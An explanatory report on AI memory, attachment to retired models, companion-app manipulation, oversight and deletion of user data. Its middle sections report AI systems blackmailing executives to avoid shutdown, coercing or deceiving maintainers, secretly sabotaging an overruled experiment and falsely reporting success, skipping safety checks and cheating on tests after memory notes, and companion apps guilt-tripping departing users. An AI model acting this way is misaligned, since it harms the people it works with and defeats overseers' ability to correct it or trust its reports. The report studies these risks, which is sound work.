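Wu covered a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. A language model sorted the posts by content, identified 22,879 that contained a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and assigned each of these one or two categories.

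| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and continuity of the relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personalised support and shared history | 11.4% |

People who post under a campaign's hashtag are likely to be among the most upset, so neither study shows how ordinary users felt. The accounts Wu studied averaged ten posts each, and a few very active people could have shifted the percentages.

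Protest over the withdrawal of GPT-4o can reflect practical loss as well as grief. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that research on companion apps supports treating the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability, but this separates the two too sharply. Someone who spent a year learning how to get good drafts from GPT-4o lost something useful, even if GPT-5 was better on average. More than a quarter of the posts in Wu's data that gave a reason said that nothing else was equivalent. Some of those people may have been wrong, but a provider that dismisses them all as infatuated will overlook real losses.

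### Manner or shared history

The switch to GPT-5 was a rough test of what people were attached to. ChatGPT stores chats and memories outside the model's weights, so the new model could use the same ones. A user who cared mainly about her shared history with the assistant should therefore have lost little.

Many users felt they had lost a great deal. One, who had named their assistant Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". For people like these, keeping the record of what they had shared did not preserve the companion, and an unfamiliar model with access to that record may even have made the loss more unsettling.

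Wu's percentages support the same conclusion, since posts cited GPT-4o's style almost three times as often as personalised support and shared history. But the categories overlap, and 63% of the posts about support and history also cited trust or the relationship. A user who wrote of losing a friend may also have been thinking of their shared past without mentioning it. When one person independently coded 200 of the posts, agreement with the language models was weaker on support and history than on the other main reasons.

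An earlier case involved Replika, an app that offers users an AI friend or partner. In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company strengthened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere. Users could still talk to their companions, but the companions now answered advances with "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) examined 12,793 Reddit posts from around that time and found that negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. On March 24 the company let people who had joined before February restore the old behaviour.

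De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues explain the reaction as a loss of identity. They cite earlier experiments in which moral character and personality mattered more than memory when people judged whether someone was still the same person. They also asked 120 Replika users to rate how much they would mourn various losses, from 0 to 100. Losing Replika scored 64, below losing a pet at 75 but above losing a favourite game character at 55. The company helped recruit these users through its own online communities, so they were probably unusually devoted. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that Replika's change produced stronger signs of loss than the switch to GPT-5.

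Users of the companion app Chai also objected when it experimentally limited the chat history they could see to the last 14 days. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) attributes their objections to how they used older conversations, both as records and as places to resume an earlier exchange. When another app, Soulmate, closed in 2023, some of the 58 users surveyed by Jaime Banks tried to recreate their companions elsewhere. Unlike the person who wrote about Rui, they evidently thought that enough of the companion could move.

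The evidence suggests that people resisted a model's withdrawal more because of its manner than because of its memory. In a five-day experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, memory did not make people feel closer to an assistant. That result fits this conclusion, but the experiment was much too short to settle it. A better experiment would take people who had used an assistant for a year and randomly change the model, the memory, both or neither.

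### Emotional appeals at goodbye

Companies can also design companions that make leaving harder. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then signed off. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies to the goodbye used an emotional appeal, such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or would hurt the companion by going. The rate ranged from 13.5% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, used no such appeals, so companion apps don't have to use them.

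The researchers then had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. People who got a plain farewell stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. People stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages when the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they left. A needier reply, "I exist solely for you", kept people for 42 seconds. Curiosity and anger explained much of the extra activity, but enjoyment did not. In a sample of people who kept writing after an appeal, three quarters repeated that they wanted to go.

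These appeals worked even without a long shared history. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. But a ten-minute difference can't show the effect of years of confiding, and appeals to guilt might work better on someone with a long attachment.

The needier appeals carried a commercial risk. When 1,137 people read such an exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, the plain farewell scored 46 out of 100 and the needy reply 70. The "one more thing" reply, which kept people chatting longest, scored 43, so it had no detectable downside for the company. Extending a chat by a minute or so does not show that these tactics could turn users into campaigners, and the experiments did not test whether repeated appeals deepen attachment.

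### Could attached users delay an urgent withdrawal?

A provider or regulator might need to withdraw a popular model within hours of discovering that it is dangerous, perhaps because it encourages vulnerable people to harm themselves. Users attached to the model could cancel their subscriptions, lobby politicians or refuse to believe the warning. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports one researcher's argument that this attachment is a safety concern because a model built to be emotionally responsive can lead people to oppose its withdrawal.

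A provider that looked only at its own interests would withdraw the model when

$$s + h > a$$

where $s$ is what it saves by no longer running the model, $h$ is the part of the model's harm that it expects to pay for itself, and $a$ is the revenue and goodwill it would lose. Attachment raises $a$. Harm to other people adds to $h$ only as far as fines, lawsuits or bad publicity make the company bear it. Replika's owner, for example, faced a possible fine of €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue.

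Users can delay a model's withdrawal, as they did with GPT-4o. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT 190 days after first removing it, and it was available for almost all of that time because OpenAI had given way to users' objections. OpenAI had already listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as an improvement in GPT-5 over GPT-4o, so it restored a model in which it had identified a risk.

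But OpenAI did eventually withdraw GPT-4o. By February 2026 it had warmer replacements to offer, few people were choosing the old model, and it gave users notice. In an emergency, the company might have none of these advantages, but it would have a much stronger reason to act than in August 2025, when it had not presented GPT-4o as too dangerous to keep. The 190 days are therefore a poor estimate of how long users could delay an urgent withdrawal.

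Other cases suggest that companies can move quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, then withdrew it within days. Few people could have become attached to that version, and an older one was ready to replace it. In October Character.AI, another companion app, announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats by late November, and it did so even though losing the chats was highly distressing for some of them.

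Do and colleagues compiled 30 cases in which companies closed or altered AI companions, 15 of them for safety, legal or similar reasons, including copyright claims and app-store rules. The list leaves out changes that companies planned and then abandoned, so it can't show how often fear of a backlash stops a change.

Sudden withdrawals may also harm people, which is a better reason for delay than revenue. For 19 of the cases, Do and colleagues analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose as soon as the changes took effect. The study measured communities rather than individuals, so some of the rise could come from distressed people posting more while others stayed quiet. The researchers also mostly chose changes that had already provoked complaints, except where users had lost access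 altogether.

Reactions tended to be worse where companies offered no help with the transition, such as a refund or a way to export conversations. Of the 30 changes, 22 came without such help and 20 without adequate notice. A provider can't give weeks of notice before withdrawing a dangerous model, but it can build an export tool and arrange crisis support long before it needs them.

### Keeping retired models

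In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It lists harm to users among its reasons, along with research, the possible welfare of models, and tests in which some Claude models misbehaved when facing replacement. Anthropic will also interview each model before retirement and record its preferences, but does not promise to act on them. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi praised these steps and said much remained to be done to keep old models accessible.

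Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paid users can still talk to the model, and developers can request access. Users' attachment has therefore already helped keep one model available, since Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because many users loved it. Anthropic makes no such promise for other models, because the cost of serving models grows roughly in proportion to how many it keeps available.

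Storing weights, serving a retired model and publishing its weights affect a later emergency differently.

| Arrangement | What users keep | Can the provider still stop the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider stores the weights | The chance that the model will return | Yes |
| Provider keeps serving the model | The model, while the provider allows it | Yes, but its users may object again |
| Provider publishes the weights | A copy that anyone with suitable computers can run | No |

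Keeping a withdrawn model's weights should make urgent withdrawal easier, because a provider that can reverse a mistake can act on a suspicion without waiting for proof. It may also prolong a public campaign, because people can still ask for the model's return. OpenAI could bring GPT-4o back within days only because it still had the weights. For a dangerous model, a longer campaign seems acceptable, since the provider can resist lobbying after it has switched the model off.

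Continued access is kinder to users, but it prolongs their attachment, and they may come to expect the same for the next model. Publishing GPT-4o's weights, as the October proposal asked, would satisfy people who want to keep it for good, but OpenAI could not withdraw the model again if someone later found a serious danger in it.

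## How accumulated knowledge can raise the cost of oversight and replacement

A company can hesitate to withdraw a model because users are attached to it, even though the model does nothing to cause this. An AI system's knowledge could also make it harder to check, correct or replace. The system could threaten to reveal something damaging (coercion), hold knowledge that people can't work without (indispensability), or depend so heavily on private histories that nobody can test its behaviour properly (opacity). Only coercion requires the system to act on an aim that conflicts with its operators' aims.

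| Threat model | Conditions | Effect on power |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | The system knows a damaging secret, has an aim that people are about to frustrate, and can reveal the secret. Its target believes it will. | The system gains power, or whoever directs it does |
| Indispensability | People need the knowledge, have no usable copy, and can't rebuild it before its loss hurts them | Usually, whoever controls the memory store gains power |
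| Opacity | Stored history changes the system's behaviour, and testers lack comparable histories | Overseers lose power, even if nobody gains it |

### Coercion in experiments

Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" experiments, published in June 2025, tested coercion directly. Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, where the models could read staff email and act on their own. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the email that the company would shut it down that afternoon and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, according to VentureBeat.

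In comparison runs, either a threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's assigned goal and the company's new direction could alone produce harmful behaviour. Some models used blackmail even when their replacement would pursue the same goal. Instructions not to endanger people or use personal affairs as leverage reduced blackmail from 96% to 37%. Claude used blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it concluded that it was being tested.

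Nolan (2025) reports in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that the researchers deliberately limited the models to a choice between failure and harm. A real agent could usually object, suggest a delay or ask someone else, so these rates don't predict how often models would blackmail people in real offices.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, from May 2026, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail in this test. Some of the improvement may come from models recognising the test. Anthropic's report on Haiku 4.5, quoted in Willison (2025), noted that the model often remarked on being in an evaluation, so the company did not trust the results to represent real situations of that kind.

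A model trained on scenarios much like the test can also pass it without becoming equally safe elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never used blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic got more general improvement from training on examples of an assistant giving thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. The company concedes that its audits can't yet rule out a Claude model choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

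Other developers' models vary widely in how often they misbehave. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in 35 workplace scenarios across seven industries. During its work, the agent could encounter a threat, such as its planned shutdown or the loss of some data access, an opportunity for coercion, deception or sabotage, both, or neither. Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in 62% of runs with both, about 35% with only one, and 0.3% with neither. With both present, the rate was 4% for GPT-5.5 and 0.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The threat wasn't always necessary, since GPT-5.4 nano misbehaved slightly more often with the opportunity alone (20%) than with both (19%). Gemini 3.1 Pro still misbehaved in a third of runs without the planted opportunity, so removing one secret from its reach would not have made it safe.

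### When a threat would work

The models in the 2025 experiments found the secret in email, so coercion doesn't require persistent memory. But a longer record is more likely to contain something damaging. An assistant that can only reply to its user can't reveal her secrets to anyone else. Connecting it to her email gives it a way to do so, as well as access to more secrets.

Suppose an executive would lose $L$ if a secret came out and $c$ if he kept a faulty system running to protect it. If he thinks the system will expose him with probability $q$ after a refusal, he has reason to give in when

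$$qL > c$$

A system facing shutdown gains nothing by exposing the executive after he refuses its demand, which should make its threat less believable. But models don't always bargain carefully. In one of the 2025 runs, Claude Sonnet 3.6 posed as an automated security system and emailed the executive's wife about the affair, without making a direct threat.

A company can reduce $q$ by cutting off the system's outgoing messages before it announces a replacement. It can also require a second person to approve any decision to keep the system, so that frightening one executive isn't enough to prevent the replacement.

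### What has happened outside tests

The closest known case outside a test involved Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. He rejected code from an autonomous agent called MJ Rathbun. According to his account in the AI Incident Database, the agent then searched the internet for personal information about him and published an attack accusing him of prejudice. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision. But the agent used information it found online rather than a confidential record, and the dispute was over rejected code rather than a shutdown. Shambaugh also writes in the database that he thinks it entirely possible that a human told the agent to retaliate.

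In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that an agent in one of its tests had created fake online identities and used them to try to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code (Alspach, 2026, *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*). The agent used deception to pursue its task, but there is no sign that it used private knowledge of the maintainer. No public account describes an assistant using a user's stored history to prevent its own replacement.

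### Knowledge that only the system holds

People can come to depend on a system even if it has no aims. Suppose an agent has scheduled repairs at a water company for six years, and its notes record which valves stick and which streets flood when a pump stops. If the notes are ordinary text that the company can read, copy and give to another model, they give the agent no power over the company. But a provider that holds the notes and won't release them does have power over the company.

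An operator replacing an AI system may need more than a copy of its notes. Some of the knowledge may be in a customised model's weights, which people can copy but can't read like a manual, or in reasoning that the provider keeps encrypted. The notes may record that a valve must stay shut but not why. Copying them may take only minutes, but the operator may then need months to check whether a new system uses them properly, and a pump could fail before the checks are finished.

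An agent that writes its own records can also leave things out. Lynch and colleagues simulated an AI lab in which an agent had two months of project history and had become the team's informal technical lead. The human project lead had overruled the agent's objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of those it concealed what it had done. Ten of the 12 models never interfered secretly, although all 12 sometimes intervened without permission.

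The researchers had searched for situations that produced failures, so these rates aren't typical. In one transcript, the agent reported a successful run and admitted the interference only when the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved inputs and whether the summary had omitted any changes. She could ask those questions because she still understood the work. An organisation without such a person might have accepted the false report.

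### Losing the ability to do without AI

A whole society could become dependent in a similar way. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025), a conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden AI takeover. These systems serve people partly because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want.

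Competition makes the process hard to stop, because a company that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't. Changes in one area can also reinforce those in another, for example when companies earn more from AI and spend some of it to influence politics. In Emerson's terms, institutions would depend less on people, but people would depend on institutions as much as before.

Memory is only a small part of this argument, but it could make the loss of human control harder to reverse. A ministry could rehire staff to decide benefit claims, but this would not restore human control if the ministry's past decisions and the reasons for them existed only in AI systems that the new staff didn't know how to check.

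*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume technological progress will continue uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. That assumption needs defending, since mass unemployment or a failed public service could provoke strikes, new laws or a change of government long before the process was complete. Other critics think power is more likely to end up with a few people, or with AI systems pursuing their own goals, than to be lost by humans in general. Defenders reply that companies and states, rather than individuals, will direct most AI systems, and that these organisations serve human interests less reliably than they seem to.

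The Pentagon replaced Claude with other companies' AI, so the switch doesn't show whether it could work without AI.

### Behaviour that a fresh account does not reveal

An assistant can pass a test on a new account and still behave differently for someone who has used it for months. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) compared models with and without memories from harmless sessions. In some of these sessions, an agent asked for confirmation during a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, and the user told it to stop asking. The agent wrote a note for future use. In a new session, it faced a simulated high-stakes task, such as changing a payment, where it should have asked the user or run a check first.

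The researchers also had agents write notes after users asked for kindness or for more rigorous criticism, and after the agents correctly updated outdated software tests.

| Later behaviour | Model | Without memory | With its own notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips a necessary check before an irreversible action | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Under 1% | 66–81% |
| Skips a necessary check before an irreversible action | Claude Opus 4.7 | Under 1% | 35–58% |
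| Prefers the user's weaker poem (after a request for kindness) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 55% |
| Finds flaws in a sound argument (after a request for rigour) | Claude Opus 4.7 | About 1% | 60% |
| Cheats on coding tasks (after repairing outdated tests) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 29% | 74% |

Nobody had attacked these systems or asked for anything harmful. The agents had mostly turned a request about one occasion into a general rule. In a sample of 599 notes about confirmation, 93% recorded broader permission than the user had given. Better notes would not solve the whole problem, because raw transcripts of the same sessions also led Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 to skip checks in 10% to 60% of cases.

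Reading a memory store is not enough to oversee an agent. The breadth of a note's wording did not consistently predict how often an agent acted unsafely, so an auditor would also have to test how the model uses the note. This also matters when a company hands the notes to a successor model, because an instruction such as "do not ask for confirmation" might be harmless with one model and dangerous with another.

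The experiments don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Liang and colleagues chose tasks where the remembered request should not have applied, and they loaded the memory automatically. A product that retrieves only relevant notes might do better. The effect also varied by model, and Claude Fable 5 was barely affected in the cheating test.

Other researchers are building tests that follow memory for longer. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tracks through later chats the claims that an agent has accepted and saved, varying how and when the subject comes up again. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) studies agents that build up harmless memories over many tasks. It warns that a worsening trend may have nothing to do with memory. In one series of emails, the trend appeared in agents with and without memory because the emails had changed. A useful test therefore has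 to give agents with and without memory the same task at the same point in the series.

### Auditing memory without exposing users

Real histories would make better tests than invented ones. They contain combinations of events that a tester would be unlikely to think of, and models are less likely to recognise a real conversation as a test. But they also contain people's illnesses, debts and quarrels, and often facts about relatives who never agreed to share them.

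Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, show how much real data can help developers predict a new model's misbehaviour. The OpenAI researchers took ChatGPT conversations from which software had removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Across several studies, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations. When a type of misbehaviour later became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method had predicted the direction of the change in 84% of cases. For the types of disallowed content that a standard set of difficult prompts also covered, the method was right in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the prompts. It could still be badly wrong about frequency, and underestimated one form of cheating in GPT-5.4 by a factor of 21.

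The privacy safeguards limit what this method can find. Williams and colleagues used chats only from people who let OpenAI improve its models with their data, and excluded temporary chats and business accounts. For technical reasons, they also left out conversations with attached files. Removing personal details protects users but can remove the detail that would have changed the model's behaviour. The method also tests one reply at a time, so it isn't designed to catch habits that develop over months.

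Rare histories make the conflict sharper. Suppose a failure appears only with a kind of history that a share $s$ of users have. An auditor who tests $n$ randomly chosen histories will miss it with probability

$$(1-s)^n$$

If one user in 10,000 has a history that triggers a failure, an auditor who tests 10,000 histories has a 37% chance of missing it, and would have to test about 30,000 to reduce that chance to 5%. On a service with 100 million users, the failure could affect 10,000 people. The calculation assumes that everyone is equally likely to take part in the audit, but people with the most sensitive histories may be the most likely to refuse.

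Using invented users avoids the privacy problem. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) used them to audit the memory of commercial assistants, but it recommends adding more personas and testing paid versions, and warns that product changes could make its findings outdated. Volunteers can donate their histories, as 80 ChatGPT users did for Dash and colleagues, but they may differ from other users. Outside researchers without access to OpenAI's records can also use public collections of chats. Williams and colleagues got weaker but still informative predictions from one.

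As a reasonable compromise, outside auditors could write the tests, and the provider could run them on the histories of users who agree and release only totals. The auditors would never see a conversation, but they would need a way to verify that the provider had run the tests as written.

### Stopping a model, a service or a memory store

A provider can switch off an AI system by withdrawing a model, closing a service or suspending the memory store, and each has different drawbacks.

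| What stops | What this achieves | What people lose |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Ends that model's behaviour, though a successor may inherit its notes | A familiar manner, and the time needed to test a replacement |
| The service | Halts every model and agent that runs through it | All the help they rely on, and access to their records unless they have an export |
| The memory store | Makes the assistant treat everyone as a new user | Personalisation, the context of unfinished work, and any safety rules in the notes |

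The right choice depends on the threat. If the system is using a secret to coerce someone, the urgent step is to cut off its outgoing messages. Erasing its memory may achieve little if the secret is still in a mailbox it can read. If the system holds indispensable knowledge, the organisation should keep the memory store and change the model, even if that starts another campaign by users who liked the old one. If the provider suspects that memory is causing bad behaviour, it can suspend the store and see whether the behaviour stops. Deleting the store would also stop behaviour caused by memory, but it would destroy the evidence and perhaps the only record of someone's work.

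Suspending an assistant's memory can also remove instructions that protect the user. For example, a user may have told the assistant never to send her address to a former partner. If the assistant loses that instruction but keeps access to her email, it becomes more dangerous to her. A provider should therefore store such restrictions separately and keep them in force when it suspends the rest of the memory.

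### Agreements with AI systems

These measures work only if people can still stop the system. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, consider more powerful future systems that people may not be able to stop. They argue that humans and such systems would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would do better by disabling the other, whatever the other did, although both would prefer peace to mutual conflict. They would give AI systems some rights that companies already have, which are to make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims (lawsuits over harm). Both sides could then make many small, profitable deals, which they would lose by attacking.

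Suppose, using invented payoffs, that peace is worth 3 to each side. A surprise attack gives the attacker 4 and the victim 0, and mutual attack gives each side 1. Each side then does better by attacking, whether its opponent is peaceful (4 rather than 3) or aggressive (1 rather than 0). If future trade adds 2 to the value of peace, each side does better by staying peaceful when its opponent is peaceful (5 rather than 4), but still does better by attacking an aggressive one. In this example, trade can sustain peace if both sides already expect it, but gives them no reason to form that expectation.

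*AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that a right not to suffer needless harm would have little effect because it would give neither side anything to trade. An enforceable contract could help when a company depends on knowledge that only an AI system has. Suppose a system that alone understood a power plant agreed to document its work if the company preserved its weights. Once the company had the documents, it would have less reason to keep its promise, but a court could enforce the deal.

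It isn't clear who the other party to such a contract would be. A single model can run in thousands of copies, each with a different memory store, and a company could replace the model while keeping the store. The company might also change the system's goals through training, perhaps making the promise irrelevant to them. Letting a system own property raises a different problem, because it could use its money to buy computing power or hire people to act for it. That could speed up the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A far more capable system might also eventually need nothing humans could offer, and trade would then give it no reason to avoid conflict with them.

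Paying an AI system for its knowledge could also make it harder to replace, because a system that expected a reward for explaining its work would have a reason to keep poor notes. Employers usually avoid this problem with people by owning the records from the start and requiring staff to keep them up to date. If an organisation can already read and copy an assistant's memory store, the same rule would be cheaper than a contract with the assistant.

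## What deletion controls remove and what remains

Suspending a memory store stops an assistant from using its records, but the provider still has them. A user who wants others to know less about her has to delete the information, and a single fact can be stored in many places.

### One diagnosis, many copies

Suppose a user tells ChatGPT that she has epilepsy and asks whether she can still drive. Her message is now in a transcript, and ChatGPT may also save "has epilepsy" as a memory and mention the condition in its memory summary. If she uploaded her neurologist's letter, her file library holds a copy, and if she connected Gmail, the assistant can find the appointment emails. Later chats about holidays or job applications may repeat the fact. She can find all of these copies, but she can't inspect safety logs, backups or, if OpenAI trains on her chats, the weights of a later model.

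ChatGPT has a separate control for most of these places, as the help page from OpenAI explains.

| What she does | What it removes or stops | What stays |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the chat | That transcript | Possibly a saved memory made from it, and any other chat that mentions the fact |
| Deletes the saved memory | The memory, and its use in later replies | The chat, and possibly a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days |
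| Selects "Don't mention this again" | Some later references to the fact | Every source |
| Selects "Delete and turn off memory" | The remembered information shown in the summary | Past chats |
| Turns off "Reference chat history" | What ChatGPT remembered from past chats, within 30 days | The chats themselves and saved memories |
| Disconnects Gmail | Future access to her email | The emails, and chats that already used them |
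| Turns off "Improve the model for everyone" | Use of her new chats for training | Her chats and memories, and anything a model has already learned |

To remove the diagnosis, she has to delete the saved memory, the chat where she first mentioned it and every other copy. If she only turns memory off, ChatGPT may remember the condition again from her old chats when she turns it back on. If there are six copies and she has a 90% chance of deleting each, independently of the others, her chance of deleting all six is only $0.9^6$, or about 53%.

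Some copies are outside her control. OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days, but it makes exceptions for security and legal duties, and for chats it has already separated from the user's account. The help page gives no time limit for backups. Even with memory off, ChatGPT can still make limited use of past context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. If ChatGPT used her condition to write a web search, the search company may have its own log of the query.

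Deleting every mention of "epilepsy" might not hide the condition. A model could still infer it from chats in which the user names a medicine, mentions a suspended driving licence and asks for jobs near a bus route.

### Claude and Gemini

Anthropic's privacy pages have listed the same 30-day limit for erasing deleted Claude chats. Terms introduced in 2025 let Anthropic keep chats for up to five years if the user allows training, but it does not use deleted chats in future training. It can keep chats that its systems flag for breaking its rules for up to two years, and their safety scores for up to seven. When Claude's memory launched, users could pause it, which keeps stored memories, or reset it, which deletes them. Those separate options are clearer than an "off" switch whose effect on old memories the user has to look up.

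Under its 2025 privacy notice for Gemini, Google deleted chats after 18 months unless users chose another period. If users turned off activity storage, Google still kept new chats for up to 72 hours. It could keep chats that human reviewers had read for up to three years, disconnected from users' accounts, even if users deleted their own copies.

The three companies therefore delete most ordinary chats fairly promptly on request. The long retention periods apply mainly to material they want for safety or improving their models, and a user usually can't tell whether that material includes her chat.

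### Traces left on a phone

In research at Georgia Tech that attracted attention in October 2026, Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues recovered AI conversations that users had deleted. Their paper, *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*, examines Android apps that run a language model entirely on the phone, not ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. People choose on-device apps partly for privacy, since no company receives their messages.

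During a conversation, the app keeps the text, encoded as numbers, in the phone's working memory. It also stores the model's key–value cache there, a set of intermediate results that saves the model from reprocessing the whole conversation for each new word. In one app, IRIS, deleting the chat removed the app's pointer to the cache but did not wipe the cache itself, which stayed in memory until a new conversation overwrote it.

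The researchers built a tool, ORISA, that finds these remnants, turns the numbers back into text and loads the cache into a working copy of the same model. An investigator can then question the revived session. Across 60 combinations of ten apps, three models and two context lengths, ORISA recovered everything within the model's active context and more than 30% of the older material that the model could no longer use. With that material restored, the revived sessions revealed about 1.7 times as much as the original ones could.

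This worked only if the app was still running when investigators seized the phone, and the researchers assumed a suspect who took no technical precautions. The finding matters most to someone who fears a search of her phone. Running a model locally keeps a provider from learning about her epilepsy, but whoever takes the phone soon afterwards might still find out. Investigators would have an easier route with a cloud assistant, because they can serve a legal demand on the provider.

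### Removing a fact from a model's weights

Software can usually find and erase an entry in a memory store. Loomba and Leong note that duties to provide access, correct errors and delete data can apply to these stores. California's privacy law also treats inferences used to profile someone as personal information, so it can regulate a system's guess that a user has epilepsy just as it can her own statement that she has it.

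Trained weights have no such entry. During training, each piece of text slightly changes many numbers that other texts also change. Ideally, "unlearning" would produce the model the company would have had without training on her chat. Retraining from the beginning without the chat would do this, but retraining a large model for each request costs far too much. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes training separate models on separate portions of the data, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of them. This method is poorly suited to a single large language model, because much of its ability comes from learning from all the data together.

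Most unlearning methods for language models instead adjust the finished weights until the model stops giving the unwanted answer. That can hide a fact without removing it. Deeb and Roger tested this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) by retraining models on some of the facts they had supposedly forgotten. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on other forgotten facts, which they could not have worked out from the ones they saw. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) shows that forgotten knowledge can also return without retraining. Models that showed 21% of the forgotten knowledge after unlearning showed 83% once the researchers stored the weights at lower precision, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run.

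Newer methods may do better. The danger from a single remark in a single chat is also smaller than these results suggest, because models mostly memorise text that is repeated many times in their training data. But nobody can easily prove to the user that her remark left no trace. Her best protection is to delete the chat, or opt out of training, before the company assembles its next training set.

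### When a court stops deletion

In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers, which were suing the company over copyright, had argued that deleted chats might contain evidence, since people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to erase their chats. The order covered the free service, most paid personal plans and many developers' accounts, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data.

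Even though a user had correctly deleted her epilepsy chat that June, OpenAI still had to keep a copy. OpenAI objected to this requirement and lost. Its general duty to save newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement that the judge approved in October. It still had to hold what it had already saved and keep preserving data from certain accounts that the publishers had identified. OpenAI said it stored the material separately and that only a small legal and security team could open it.

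The publishers also wanted chats that users had not deleted. In January 2026 a district judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give them 20 million chats with identifying details removed. A court can therefore override a provider's promise to delete data, even in a case where the user has no part. Information that the provider never stored is much safer from such an order.

### Chats as assets in a bankruptcy

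When a provider fails, its users' records can pass to a company they have never heard of. Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and sought to sell substantially all its assets, according to the court notice reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The company had about 12 million monthly users. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of its technology, but the deal excluded users' data and chats, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?*

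Another bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, wanted the platform and its chats. It was formed on November 13, one day before Character.AI selected it, according to court filings and state records cited by Hong (2026) in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. The sale would include IP addresses and the risk scores Character.AI had assigned to users it flagged. Forty-two attorneys general opposed the sale, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), which also reports more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

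Character.AI had told users in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." But the states argued that the buyer would not have to follow that policy or honour deletion requests (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). The deal also depended on a court order that would move the chats without users' further consent (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

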